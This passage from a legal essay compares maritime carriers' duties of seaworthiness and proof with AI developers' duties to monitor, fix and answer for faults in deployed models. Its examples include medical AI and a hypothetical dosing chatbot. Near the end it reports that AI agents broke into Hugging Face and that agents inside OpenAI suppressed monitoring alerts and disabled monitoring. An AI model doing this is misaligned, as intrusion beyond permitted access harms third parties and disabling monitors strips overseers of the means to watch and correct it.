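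This saving depends on the filter detecting the harm. If an update produces a kind of mistake the filter was not designed to catch, the reviewers will never see it and their count will stay low. The developer could check for this by sampling outputs the filter had passed. But if the filter performs as advertised, only about one passed output in a million is harmful, so a sample of 80,000 will usually contain none. A sample that size would reveal a new fault only if the fault were fairly common. To find rarer ones, the developer would still depend on complaints and on testers who know where to look.

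Hospitals have experience with alarms that are often wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program, warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The program monitors patients rather than another AI system, but its users face the same problem of deciding which alerts to investigate.

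### Monitoring clinical AI

Medicine should be one of the easier fields in which to monitor AI, because a program that reads scans has a definite job and later tests often show whether it was right. But in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and propose replacing them with formal statistical tests.

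The hospital would first compare its current patients and results with those from before the program went into use. The patients might be older, the scanner might be new, or a disease might have become more common, as flu does in winter. The link between symptoms and diagnosis might also have changed, for example because doctors had adopted new guidelines. None of this proves that the program has become less accurate, so the hospital would then test its performance directly.

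For that test, the hospital chooses in advance τ, the largest fall in performance it will tolerate. The starting assumption is that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the program's accuracy before use and M₁ is its accuracy now. The hospital raises an alarm only when there is strong enough evidence against this assumption. If accuracy was 94% at the start and τ was two percentage points, the hospital would need strong evidence that accuracy had fallen below 92%. It would then look for the patients most affected, because a steady average can hide a serious decline in one group, and use their cases to correct the program.

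A method like this would help a court because the hospital would have to write down beforehand how large a decline matters and how often it will accept a false alarm or a missed decline. Choosing those numbers is a medical judgement, though. A hospital that set τ too high could follow the procedure perfectly while patients came to harm.

The main practical obstacle is finding out what the right answers were. A doctor may have to review each case, or the hospital may have to wait months for the outcome. Hospitals sometimes use an earlier result instead, such as whether a patient returned within 30 days rather than 90, but Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can become unreliable. They also consider letting the program keep learning from new patients, which would adapt it quickly. They prefer formal tests, because continual learning needs a steady supply of right answers and requires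 auditors to check a program that keeps changing.

The paper argues for an approach and lists the problems still to solve, but it gives no evidence that the tests protect patients. It covers only programs that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, so the tests would not carry over directly to a medical chatbot, which can word the same answer in many ways and invent facts.

To show how rare proper monitoring is, Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, a review first released as a preprint by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024). They read the public summaries of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 "contained a prospective study for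 post-market surveillance". This is a narrower criterion than having a plan, since a manufacturer might follow up complaints without running a study. A manufacturer might also monitor its product without mentioning this in the summary, so the 9% is better evidence of limited disclosure than of limited monitoring.

In a newer count, Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered clinical trials, and only 3 of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival. This count covers trials, so it doesn't show that monitoring has fallen from 9% to 2.5%. They also note that the FDA receives manufacturer reports that the public cannot see. Faults do emerge after release. The paper cites an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half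 of them within a year of clearance.

Some deployers have built their own monitoring. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team set up in 2019 to develop algorithms and put them into clinical use. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024, with a separate plan for each algorithm. Since a specialist team took about five years to do this, a small hospital using purchased software may need the manufacturer's help.

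Monitoring becomes harder when AI replaces the people who would have noticed its mistakes. While radiologists still read every chest X-ray, their disagreements with the program reveal errors on both sides. If the program reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, that check disappears. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should re-read a random selection. Re-reading takes up some of the time the program was supposed to save, and a hospital should account for this when it decides whether to automate.

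### Blind spots

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) describe the information needed to find faults as spread across several groups. The company hosting a model can know which businesses use it. A business that builds a product on the model can know how people use that product. People affected by a decision may be the only ones who know it harmed them.

Suppose a recruiter uses a hosted model to rank job applications, and the model tends to rank women lower. The developer may have the applications and the rankings but not know whom the recruiter hired. The recruiter knows whom it hired but sees only its own vacancies, where the pattern may be too weak to notice. A rejected applicant might suspect unfairness without knowing that an AI system was involved. To find the fault, someone would have to combine records from many recruiters, and their contracts with the developer may forbid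 that. According to the NIST study, privacy commitments to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs.

If the deployer runs the model on its own computers, the developer may not learn of faults unless the deployer reports them. Deployers can miss faults too, because employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts. With open-weight models, there may be no central record of use.

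A fair monitoring duty would have to account for these limits. Like the carrier that was never told about the dangerous goods on the *Kapitan Sakharov*, a developer could rely on a deployer's description of its business until it had reason to doubt that description.

If the duty covered only what a developer had recorded, a company could reduce its duty by keeping no records. The better measure is what a careful developer in its position would have recorded or arranged to learn from others. For example, a contract could require deployers to report serious faults and give them an address that someone checks. The developer would still miss some faults, but it would have less reason to avoid looking for them.

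### The conflict with privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and sometimes about their opposition to the government. A developer that monitors for faults must process these conversations, and usually has to store some and let employees read them. Hackers can steal the stored records, and a court or the police can demand them. People who know this may stop asking the questions they most need answered in private. Monitoring reduces every user's privacy, though in the examples above 9,999 conversations in 10,000 contain no harmful answer. A legal duty to monitor would make the problem worse, because no developer could then promise not to monitor conversations.

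Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, accept much of this. They warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, and compare its extreme form to a much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on users' own devices. Shipowners don't face this conflict, because inspecting a ship's hold reveals nothing about the merchant's politics.

Sampling addresses part of the objection. A developer with 10 million conversations a day does not need to read most of them, and it can remove names from those it does read, but the time and details of a conversation can still identify the person. The developer could instead use only conversations that people volunteer. But people with the most sensitive questions are probably the least likely to volunteer, so faults in the answers they receive would be the hardest to find.

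An automatic filter also protects privacy, because it can check a conversation without anyone reading it and the developer can then delete the text. But the filter in the earlier example would send reviewers about ten harmless outputs for every harmful one, exposing the conversations of many people who had received good answers.

Aggregation goes further by having a program sort conversations into groups and showing staff only a description of each group. Anthropic has shared grouped data with outside partners through Anthropic Insights, after reviewing whether this would compromise users' privacy. Some of the results revealed breaches of Anthropic's rules, so summaries can expose misuse, but they are less likely to expose a subtle error. A summary such as "questions about children's medicines" would not help someone find the one answer with a misplaced decimal point.

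Incident reports intrude least, because the developer can read only the conversations that users choose to send. But Anthropic's engineers had trouble in 2025 because they could not freely examine conversations that nobody had sent in. In medicine, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays* says that incident reports are probably not enough on their own, because people report so few of the problems they have with medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of such reports for AI devices and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading.

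The privacy objection is convincing against a duty to store and read everything, but much weaker against a duty to monitor by the least intrusive method likely to find the fault. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, complaints and occasional volunteers may be enough. A chatbot that recommends doses justifies regular random samples, provided the developer keeps them only briefly and records who reads them. Stein and Dunlop also mention restricting monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. This would leave most private conversations alone, but it would miss the patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a dose.

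The law should also treat the developer's access to conversations separately from the government's. A developer can look for wrong doses without sending anyone's conversations to the government, and a regulator can usually check the monitoring by examining the method, the error rates and how the developer responds to alarms. If a regulator needs to see the conversations, it could ask a judge for permission, as it might before searching someone's letters.

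## What reasonable care requires once a fault is known

A developer that finds a fault must decide what to do while people are still using the system, a choice similar to one ships' masters have long faced. Switching the system off at once may take away something useful, but waiting for a better repair leaves more people exposed to the fault.

### A leaking ship

The prudent owner test needs new wording for a ship that becomes unfit at sea. Tan explains that under Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules, a court would ask whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have continued the voyage without making whatever repairs were possible. Suppose a hatch cover cracks in mid-ocean. A prudent owner might let the ship carry on if the crew had sealed the crack with canvas and the forecast was good, but not if the crew had left the crack open and the canvas unused. As at departure, a carrier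 has still used due diligence if its crew could not reasonably have found the crack.

English courts dealt with such cases long before Article 14. According to Girvin, the common law required a shipowner to keep the ship seaworthy during the voyage if there was a reasonable opportunity to do so and the repair would not cause unreasonable delay or expense. In the *Rona* (1884), a wooden ship stranded on a shoal off Staten Island soon after leaving its moorings in New York. A tug helped it get under way again, but it was taking in water. The master sailed on to London without repairs, and in heavy weather seawater came through the deck and damaged a cargo of flour. The court held that the master had been negligent and that the shipowner was liable.

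Shipowners could contract out of much of this duty. Girvin cites the *Cressington* (1891) for the rule that an owner is not liable for a master's failure to stop a leak if the contract excuses the original and continuing cause of the damage. The Hague–Visby Rules' exception for negligent management can have a similar effect.

Due diligence also requires less at sea than in port. Von Ziegler (2009) writes in *The Liability of the Contracting Carrier* that the duty is relative, and that the level of care differs depending on whether a ship is under way, at berth or in dry dock. In dry dock, a careful carrier would replace a corroded pipe. At berth, the carrier might hire a local firm to weld it, and at sea, the engineers might clamp it and check it every hour.

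This allowance ends when the ship reaches a port of refuge. Girvin notes that a master may put in there for repairs without breaking the contract, but that the ship must not leave until it is seaworthy again.

The developer of a hosted model can nearly always repair it properly, like the owner of a ship in dry dock. It can claim the allowance for ships at sea only briefly, while it works out what has gone wrong. An engineer who has just learned of a fault may have to use a crude filter, but a developer still relying on that filter a month later needs a better reason. The rule about ports of refuge also applies. Once a developer has taken a dangerous system offline, it has time to repair the system properly and should not put it back into service with the same fault.

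### Five possible responses

A developer can warn people about a fault, restrict what the system does, patch it, roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it. The table gives rough estimates for a hosted model whose developer has prepared for each response.

| Response | Likely speed | Whom it reaches | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Hours | People who read the warning | Many ignore it, and attackers may learn of the fault |
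| Restrict | Hours | Everyone who uses the affected feature | Blocks harmless requests too |
| Patch | Days to weeks | Every user | May create new faults |
| Roll back | Hours to days | Every user | Brings back old faults and may break products built on the new version |
| Withdraw | Minutes to hours | Every user | Removes the service from people who depend on it |

A careful developer will often use several of these in turn. Suppose the hypothetical medicine chatbot starts giving wrong doses for children. The developer could block questions about children's doses that afternoon, refer parents to a pharmacist, warn anyone who had recently asked about them, and spend the next two weeks on a patch.

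Patching a model is less predictable than tightening a nut, because retraining it to give correct doses for children may change its answers about adults. The developer therefore has to test those answers again too. Rolling back to the previous version is safer in one respect, because its faults are better known from use, but it works only if the developer has kept that version and the software that ran it. The ISM Code, as quoted by Sooksripaisarnkit, calls for regular testing of stand-by arrangements and equipment on ships. A developer's equivalent is the previous version, and a careful company would practise restoring it.

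Past incidents show that developers can act within days once they recognise a problem. Microsoft took down Tay within a day in 2016, and OpenAI began to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it in April 2025. Anthropic's problems with Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026 lasted for weeks, largely because its tests missed them. These cases are too few to establish a normal repair time, but they suggest that a court assessing a slow repair should ask separately when the developer ought to have understood the fault and how long it took to act after that.

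Courts also have to decide which repair methods a developer should know about. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but that reasonable care would not require research methods that few people use yet. An English judge reasoned similarly about ships in 1926, saying that an owner may have to add an improvement once it is well known or once someone has established the danger, but does not have to fit instruments that nobody had invented when the ship sailed.

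Choi suggests that courts could instead judge AI developers by customary care, the standard they apply to doctors and lawyers. A developer would then meet its duty by following an accepted practice, even if other experts preferred a different one. This would be fair where specialists disagree, for example about whether to retrain a model or put a filter in front of it. It would work badly for repair deadlines, because if every company were slow, each could cite the others' slowness as accepted practice. Choi notes that under ordinary reasonable care, complying with industry standards is not enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions.

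### Comparing the cost of a repair with the harm

How quickly a developer should act depends on how much harm the fault is doing and how much the response would cost. American courts often compare the two with the Hand formula. It comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone there. Under the formula, a person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if

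B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

A hypothetical fault does $2,000 of harm in 1 of every 200,000 conversations, in a service with a million conversations a day. It harms about five people a day, at a total cost of $10,000. A patch will be ready in 14 days, so waiting for it would cost $140,000. Rolling back today would prevent all of this harm and cost $60,000, including the losses of customers who rely on the new version. The rollback costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that simply waits is negligent.

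The two costs are equal at six days. If the patch were due in four days, waiting would cost $40,000 and the formula would not require a rollback. But the developer has to repeat the comparison whenever the date slips. Otherwise, a company that always expects its patch by the end of the week could let the fault run for months without ever making a decision that looked careless. Suppose the developer learns on the fourth day that the patch needs another ten days. Waiting would then cost another $100,000, so the developer should roll back, even though waiting was reasonable on the first day.

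The comparison also changes when there are other ways to reduce the harm. Suppose a warning would cost $5,000 and prevent 30% of the harm. Blocking the affected questions would prevent 90% of it but cost $2,500 a day, mainly because users with harmless questions would get no answer. Over 14 days, blocking would cost $35,000, compared with $5,000 for the warning.

| Response | Cost of response | Remaining harm | Total |
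|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the patch | $0 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Warn users | $5,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
| Block the affected questions | $35,000 | $14,000 | $49,000 |
| Roll back | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

Blocking has the lowest total. Rolling back would cost a further $25,000 to prevent $14,000 of harm, so the formula does not require it of a developer willing to block the questions. But if the patch would take more than about 17 days, the daily cost of blocking would make the rollback cheaper. A court would miss this if it compared the rollback only with doing nothing.

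The burden on users has to count as well as the burden on the developer. Otherwise a company with little revenue at stake could block half of its service and treat the burden as close to zero.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, doubts that the formula works well for AI. Nobody can say what it would take to ensure that a network with billions of parameters never errs, so B has no clear value. After an accident, a court may assume that the developer should have done more. This objection is serious when the developer did not know about the fault, but much weaker once the fault is known. A developer can estimate what a rollback would cost, and its records may show how often the fault occurs.

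Htin argues that failing to patch a known fault would be negligent, much as it would be for a car manufacturer to fail to issue a recall, and that the law could require repairs sooner than it does for cars because developers can often send them over the internet. Software repairs are easier to deliver, but the comparison leaves out the work of making and testing them. Sending a new version to every user may take little effort even if the developer has spent a month making sure that it is safe.

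Htin would also count some faults as known even if the developer had never seen them in its own system. If a way to bypass safeguards appeared often enough in a shared database, every developer would have to protect against it, and ignorance of the database would be no defence. That seems fair for a large company with a security team. A small developer would need the database to be easy to search, and developers of either size would need time to check whether their own models had the weakness.

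### Rare disasters and uncertain estimates

The calculation above assumes that the developer knows the rate and size of the harm, but it may know neither on the day a complaint arrives. Suppose it has one report of a fault and thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is real and causing $10,000 of harm a day. An update already scheduled for 14 days from now will remove the fault. The expected harm until then is $14,000, which does not justify a $60,000 rollback.

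A 10% chance that a fault is real may not justify a rollback, but it may still justify an investigation. Suppose engineers could find out whether the fault is real in a day for $5,000. If it is, the developer loses $10,000 during that day and then spends $60,000 on the rollback, for a total of $70,000 instead of the $140,000 it would lose by doing nothing. A 10% chance of saving $70,000 is worth $7,000, which is more than the investigation costs. So a developer that is too unsure to roll back may still be negligent if it doesn't investigate.

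Catastrophic harm is harder to deal with, because the right response can depend entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a weakness in a model might help someone cause $50 billion of damage. If the daily chance of this is one in a million, the expected harm over 14 days is $700,000, and the developer should roll back. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $7,000, and the developer should wait. No realistic amount of testing could distinguish between these two probabilities. An expert hired by the developer and one hired by a victim could each choose a defensible number and reach opposite conclusions.

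The formula also assumes that the threat of paying damages will make the developer take the precaution. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage. If the chance of that damage is one in a million a day, the company's expected loss over 14 days is at most $14,000, which is less than the cost of the rollback. A company that cared only about its own money would wait, although waiting would be legally negligent.

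Sea law has a simpler approach to small defects that could lead to disaster. In the *Arianna*, a 1987 case that Girvin quotes, the judge said that a prudent owner might well repair even a trivial defect before sailing if it could endanger the ship or cargo "even in a remote contingency". A court applying this rule would not need to estimate how likely the disaster was. The same rule would suit AI faults that could contribute to mass casualties, at least where the developer can block the dangerous use at little expense. It would be too strict as a general rule, because almost any fault in a widely used model could conceivably contribute to something terrible, and the developer could never leave the system running.

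A law could use the Hand formula for ordinary faults and name a few kinds of danger that require immediate restriction, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Lawmakers would have to keep the list short and review it, because each entry would block some legitimate uses, such as a hospital's research on a dangerous virus.

### The repair dilemma

A carrier that stops for repairs may deliver the cargo late. Tan repeats an objection by Tsimplis, another maritime lawyer, that this puts the carrier in an absurd position under the Rotterdam Rules. It may be liable for the delay under Article 21 if it stops, and for the defect under Article 14 if it sails on.

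Berlingieri points out that under Article 21, delivery is late only if the carrier misses an agreed delivery time. The drafters rejected a proposal that would also have made a carrier late if it took longer than a diligent carrier reasonably would. Berlingieri leaves open whether a court could infer an agreed time from the nature of the goods, so a carrier of fresh strawberries might still have a deadline even if the contract doesn't state one.

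Even a carrier that misses an agreed date has a defence. According to Von Ziegler, the Rules relieve a carrier of liability for loss, damage or delay if it proves that the cause was not its fault. A carrier that stops to repair storm damage should therefore escape liability. If its own staff neglected a pump, it may have to pay for that neglect whether it stops or sails on, though stopping may reduce the amount. The remaining dilemma is that a court may later find the stop unnecessary, or the decision to sail on reckless.

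Withdrawing an AI service raises a similar problem, often a worse one, because the service may be preventing harm as well as causing it. Suppose the medicine chatbot has the fault described earlier, which does $10,000 of harm a day, but also warns ten people a day about dangerous drug combinations. If each warning prevents $2,000 of harm, the service prevents $20,000 of harm a day, so withdrawing it would leave users $10,000 a day worse off, even if the withdrawal cost the developer nothing.

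Courts would hear mostly about harm from leaving a faulty chatbot running, because a patient who followed a wrong dose can show a judge the conversation, while one who took a dangerous drug combination when the chatbot was offline has no such record. Developers worried about being sued would therefore tend to withdraw services too readily. Concern about revenue would tend to have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The law could help by requiring developers to record, when they make the decision, what they expect users to lose under each option.

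The developer can often keep part of the service running instead of withdrawing all of it. It could keep the warnings about drug combinations and switch off advice on doses, or send questions about doses to a human pharmacist. If it has to withdraw the whole service, it should tell users where else to get help. Businesses that depend on a model can prepare by arranging a substitute to use for a few days.

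The Rotterdam Rules protect carriers that must act against a customer's interests for safety. Von Ziegler explains that a carrier may unload or destroy goods that become dangerous, and may sacrifice cargo at sea when this is reasonable for the common safety, without breaching its duty to care for the cargo. An AI law could similarly prevent a business customer from suing a developer for breaking a promise of uninterrupted service if the developer reasonably suspended a feature because of a dangerous fault.

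At sea, when a master sacrifices some property to save the rest, the owners of the surviving property share the loss. The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* asked the cargo owners to share their losses under this rule. The United Nations commentary on the 2002 draft describes such sacrifices as specifically maritime, and the drafters did not extend the rule to transport by land. AI contracts normally have no such rule. If a developer switches off a feature to protect a thousand customers and one clinic has to cancel appointments, the clinic bears the loss alone. Automatic refunds would be a crude substitute, because the subscription fee may be far smaller than the loss.

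### Hosted models, customers' copies and open weights

These calculations assume a hosted model, which the developer can repair for every user at once. A bad patch installed everywhere puts all of those users at risk, much as fitting a bad valve to every ship in a fleet endangers every cargo rather than just one.

A careful developer may first try a patch on a small group of users. Suppose a known fault does $10,000 of harm a day, and the patch has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that would do $1 million of harm a day across the whole service. The developer would discover the new fault after one day. Releasing the patch to everyone has an expected harm of $50,000. Releasing it to 1% of users for a day reduces that to $500, but the other 99% keep the old fault for another day, which adds $9,900. The total is $10,400, so the slower release is more careful. If the old fault were doing $100,000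 of harm a day, the expected harm during the trial would be about $99,500, and the developer should release the patch to everyone or block the dangerous feature during the trial.

Some customers run a copy of the model on their own computers, as a hospital might to keep patients' records inside the building. The developer can write a patch, but the hospital has to install it and may want to test it with its own equipment first. If 400 hospitals have a faulty version and each week half of those still using it install the patch, 25 will still be running the faulty version after four weeks.

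A developer taking reasonable care would keep an up-to-date list of customers, tell them plainly how dangerous the fault is, and supply a patch that a busy hospital can install without rebuilding its other software. It would also contact the hospitals that don't respond. After that, most of the responsibility for further delay shifts to the hospital. A contract could settle in advance how soon the hospital must install urgent repairs, and whether the developer may disable a copy remotely if the hospital misses that deadline. Many hospitals would have good reason to refuse a remote off switch, because a mistake or an attack could shut down the software in the middle of a working day.

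The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a corrected version. This may do some harm, because an attacker can compare the two versions to find the weakness and exploit it in copies that nobody has replaced. The developer could reduce this risk by warning companies that host the model for many users shortly before the public, though this would do little for people who run the model at home.

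A fault can therefore do far more harm in an open-weight model. Suppose copies with the same $10,000-a-day fault initially handle a million conversations a day, and their use halves every year. The total harm is about $5.3 million, compared with $140,000 for the hosted model patched after 14 days. If an early warning persuaded half the users to switch to a corrected version at once, about $2.6 million of harm would remain. A test that was certain to find the fault would be worth far more before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, and under the Hand formula, the developer would have to spend more on it.

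Open weights have one advantage that the calculation leaves out. A competent user can repair a copy without waiting for the developer, and outside researchers can examine the model and share a correction, whereas users of a hosted model depend on one company to fix it. How much this reduces the harm depends on how many users have the skill and time to make repairs or apply corrections. A small business that downloaded the model to save money may have neither.

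### Who pays for upkeep

A promise of maintenance suits a time charter because the steady hire payments can fund continuing repairs. Lord Roche explained in 1936 that under a common version of this promise, the owners must take "all reasonable and proper steps" to fix whatever breaks, but they do not guarantee that the ship will always work (quoted in Girvin). Many time charters also have an off-hire clause, under which the customer stops paying while a breakdown keeps the ship out of service, so a slow repair costs the owner money.

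The customer has to accept some interruption in return. In the *Hongkong Fir* case, a ship spent five months under repair during a 24-month charter, and the court held that this did not end the contract.

A subscription to a hosted model can work much the same way. Suppose upkeep of the medicine chatbot costs $1 million a year. At a million conversations a day, that is less than a third of a cent each, which a paying service could probably recover. If subscribers also stopped paying while the service was down, the developer would have a reason to repair it quickly, but also a reason not to take it offline. The contract could avoid discouraging a shutdown by reducing the fee for a dangerous fault whether or not the developer had switched the service off.

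The wording of the promise also matters. The charter of the tanker *Trade Nomad* required the owner to "maintain or restore" the ship when the passage of time, wear and tear or any event made this necessary. The court held that the clause covered only defects that arose after the customer took over the ship, which excluded failures in the tank-washing system that were present from the start. A similar clause in a software contract would be nearly useless for many AI faults, because a model does not wear out, and a wrong dose discovered in the second year may have been in the model since its release. A maintenance promise for AI should therefore cover every fault the developer learns about during the contract, whenever it began.

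Free hosted services have no subscription income to pay for repairs, but many earn money from advertising or help to sell a paid version. The developer also pays to run the service, so it can hardly argue that it has no budget for keeping it safe. A volunteer who publishes an open-weight model may well have no such budget, but Choi would hold an unpaid hobbyist to the same standard of knowledge as a paid expert. That standard is less harsh if the duty depends on what the person can still do, since posting a warning costs very little. Companies that earn money by hosting the volunteer's model control the copies they run and could pay for more expensive repairs.

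Choi adds that some courts may find that the developer of a free service owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen at release. That argument is much weaker once the developer learns of the fault. If a volunteer receives a credible report that a model is recommending dangerous doses for children, the next child is a foreseeable victim, even though the volunteer has never dealt with the family.

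## Who is liable for harm after release and who must prove it

If a chatbot's fault leads to a child taking the wrong dose, the parent may be unable to show what the developer did about the fault, because the developer holds the test results, the complaints and the record of its decision to wait for a patch. A good claim can therefore fail for lack of evidence if the parent must prove carelessness, but a careful company that kept poor records may have to pay if the developer must prove care. Cargo owners and carriers have the same problem, and the sea conventions deal with it by shifting the burden of proof back and forth between them.

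### The order of proof

Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, quotes a 1951 judgment for the usual order of proof under the Hague–Visby Rules. The cargo owner first makes out a basic case, for example by showing that the carrier received dry rice and delivered wet rice. The carrier may then prove that one of the listed exceptions covers the damage. To defeat the exception, the cargo owner must prove that the ship was unseaworthy and that this caused the damage. The carrier can still escape liability by proving that it exercised due diligence.

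Article 17 of the Rotterdam Rules keeps this alternation but changes what each side has to prove.

| Turn | Hague–Visby Rules | Rotterdam Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo owner | The goods suffered damage in the carrier's charge | The same |
| Carrier | A listed exception, which may be its crew's negligent navigation | The cause was not its fault or that of anyone it answers for, or a listed event such as a storm caused the damage |
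| Cargo owner | The ship was unseaworthy at departure, and this caused the damage | The carrier's fault contributed to the listed event, or unseaworthiness at any time probably contributed to the damage |
| Carrier | Due diligence up to departure | For unseaworthiness, due diligence throughout the voyage, or that the unseaworthiness was not a cause |

The word "probably" in the third row helps the cargo owner, who was not on board and may never learn exactly how the water got in. Article 17 also lets a court divide the loss when the carrier is responsible for only some of its causes.

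English law may be moving in the same direction without the new convention. In *Volcafe* (2018), a case about coffee beans damaged by condensation in their containers, the UK Supreme Court held that a carrier accused of failing to look after cargo must disprove negligence or prove an exception. Carey reports an argument that courts should now treat seaworthiness claims the same way. Critics of *Volcafe* object that the court relied on an English doctrine to interpret an international treaty.

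In a claim about the medicine chatbot, the parent would show that the child became ill after taking the dose it recommended. If the developer proved that the clinic offering the chatbot had switched off its warnings, the parent would have to show that a fault in the model probably contributed, and the developer would have to prove that it had taken care since release. The parent would never have to explain how the model produced its answer.

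The claimant's first step in proving a case would be harder than it is at sea. A bill of lading records the condition of the goods when the carrier receives them, so rice that arrives wet is good evidence that something went wrong on the way. No such document records a patient's health before a conversation with a chatbot. A rejected loan applicant would find it even harder to prove harm, because the lender may have been right to refuse.

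### The nautical fault exception

The exception for negligent navigation and management is the carrier's most unusual defence. An employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but the Hague–Visby Rules excuse a carrier when its employees are careless in navigating or managing the ship. Judges have defended this by saying that owners have little control over navigation at sea. Sir Norman Hill gave the drafters a more commercial reason in a speech that Carey quotes. He called the list of exceptions "the shipowners' clause" and reminded the cargo owners that the shipowners had already accepted the clause on seaworthiness and care of the cargo.

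The exception covers care of the ship but not care of the cargo, and courts can find the two hard to separate. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1929, workers repairing the *Canadian Highlander* left a hatch badly covered, and rain damaged a cargo of tinplate. The carrier argued that the hatch was part of the ship, but it lost because the hatch covers were there to protect the cargo.

The Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules both dropped the exception, which the maritime lawyer Myburgh has called "an unprincipled anachronism on the verge of extinction". Neither of the old reasons for it would justify a similar exception for AI developers. Developers directly control the work of the engineers who run their hosted models, and the people those engineers' mistakes may harm never took part in a bargain like the one Hill described.

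### Contractors and suppliers

The *Muncaster Castle* decision of 1961 established that a carrier cannot hand over its duty by hiring someone else to do the work. Carey adds that lacking the expertise to check a contractor's work is no excuse. But the duty begins only when the ship comes into the carrier's "orbit", in Lord Radcliffe's word, so the carrier is not liable for earlier bad work that a careful inspection would have missed.

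This limit suits a company that builds a medicine chatbot on another firm's model. The firm that originally trained the model is like a shipbuilder, so the company should test the model carefully but should not be liable for faults that careful testing would have missed. If the company later hires a contractor to retrain the model on medical questions, the contractor is like the fitter who left the nuts loose, and the company is liable for the contractor's mistakes.

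Responsibility is less clear when a supplier updates the model behind a company's chatbot while the chatbot is in service. The company is already operating the chatbot, but it may not have asked for the change or had a chance to test it. Holding the company responsible would encourage it to demand notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version for a while. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get either, which is a reason to let the victim sue the supplier as well.

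The party that pays the victim may not recover the full amount from the party at fault. Carey quotes a standard contract for managing autonomous ships that normally caps the manager's liability to the shipowner, even for negligence, at ten times the annual fee. If the fee were $50,000, a shipowner that had to pay cargo owners $2 million because of the manager's mistake could recover only $500,000.

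### Logs and shipwrecks

Tan, the critic of Article 14, objects that a carrier cannot prove it took proper care once the ship is wrecked. Much of the evidence about a ship's condition at departure is on shore, in repair bills and survey reports. If the duty lasts the whole voyage, the carrier may also have to show, for example, what its engineers did on the ninth day at sea. If the ship has sunk, the engine-room log may be lost and the engineers may be dead.

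Better records have weakened this objection. Large cargo ships now carry voyage data recorders. In 2016, American investigators recovered one from the wreck of the *El Faro*, more than 4,500 metres down. It held about 26 hours of audio from the bridge. Such audio is little help in showing that a pump was neglected, but an autonomous ship would send much more data ashore. Carey thinks the carrier should bear the burden of proof for such ships because it has the records.

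The same reasoning applies with more force to a hosted model, because an accident involving a chatbot does not destroy the developer's logs. These can show which version gave the answer, when the first complaint arrived and how long it took someone to read it. A developer with these records has less excuse than a carrier for failing to prove what it did.

But the defendant also controls the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general told the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). Unlike a ship's engine, an AI system may also interfere with the records of its own operation. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside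 the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Privacy also limits the logs, since a careful developer may delete conversations after a few weeks. The developer can still keep its test results, alarms and repair decisions for years, because most of these contain nothing private about users, and it can give users an easy way to save their conversations. It would be unfair to count deleting conversations for privacy against the developer, so a court should draw a conclusion against it from a missing record only if a careful developer would have kept that record.

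Tan's objection still applies in full to open-weight models. The harmful answer came from a copy on a stranger's computer, and both the victim and the developer may have no record of it. The developer can still prove what it did before release and what warnings it published, so it should have to prove only that.

### Misuse by a deployer

Suppose the medicine chatbot is approved only for adults, but a clinic offers it on its children's ward. The clinic's mistake might count as a crew error, because the clinic runs the system day to day while the developer is elsewhere. It might instead count as an act of the cargo owner, because the clinic is a customer using the system for its own business.

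Whether the clinic counts as crew or as a shipper matters most under a continuing duty. The Hague–Visby Rules excuse the carrier for loss caused by its crew's negligent navigation or by the shipper's act or omission. The Rotterdam Rules drop the first excuse and keep the second. Under a Rotterdam-style law, a developer would therefore be liable for the clinic's mistake if the clinic counted as crew, but would have a defence if it counted as a shipper.

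The developer is usually more like a shipper than a carrier, because it cannot hire, train or dismiss the clinic's staff as a carrier can its crew. A developer that dictates how the clinic must use the system is more like a carrier.

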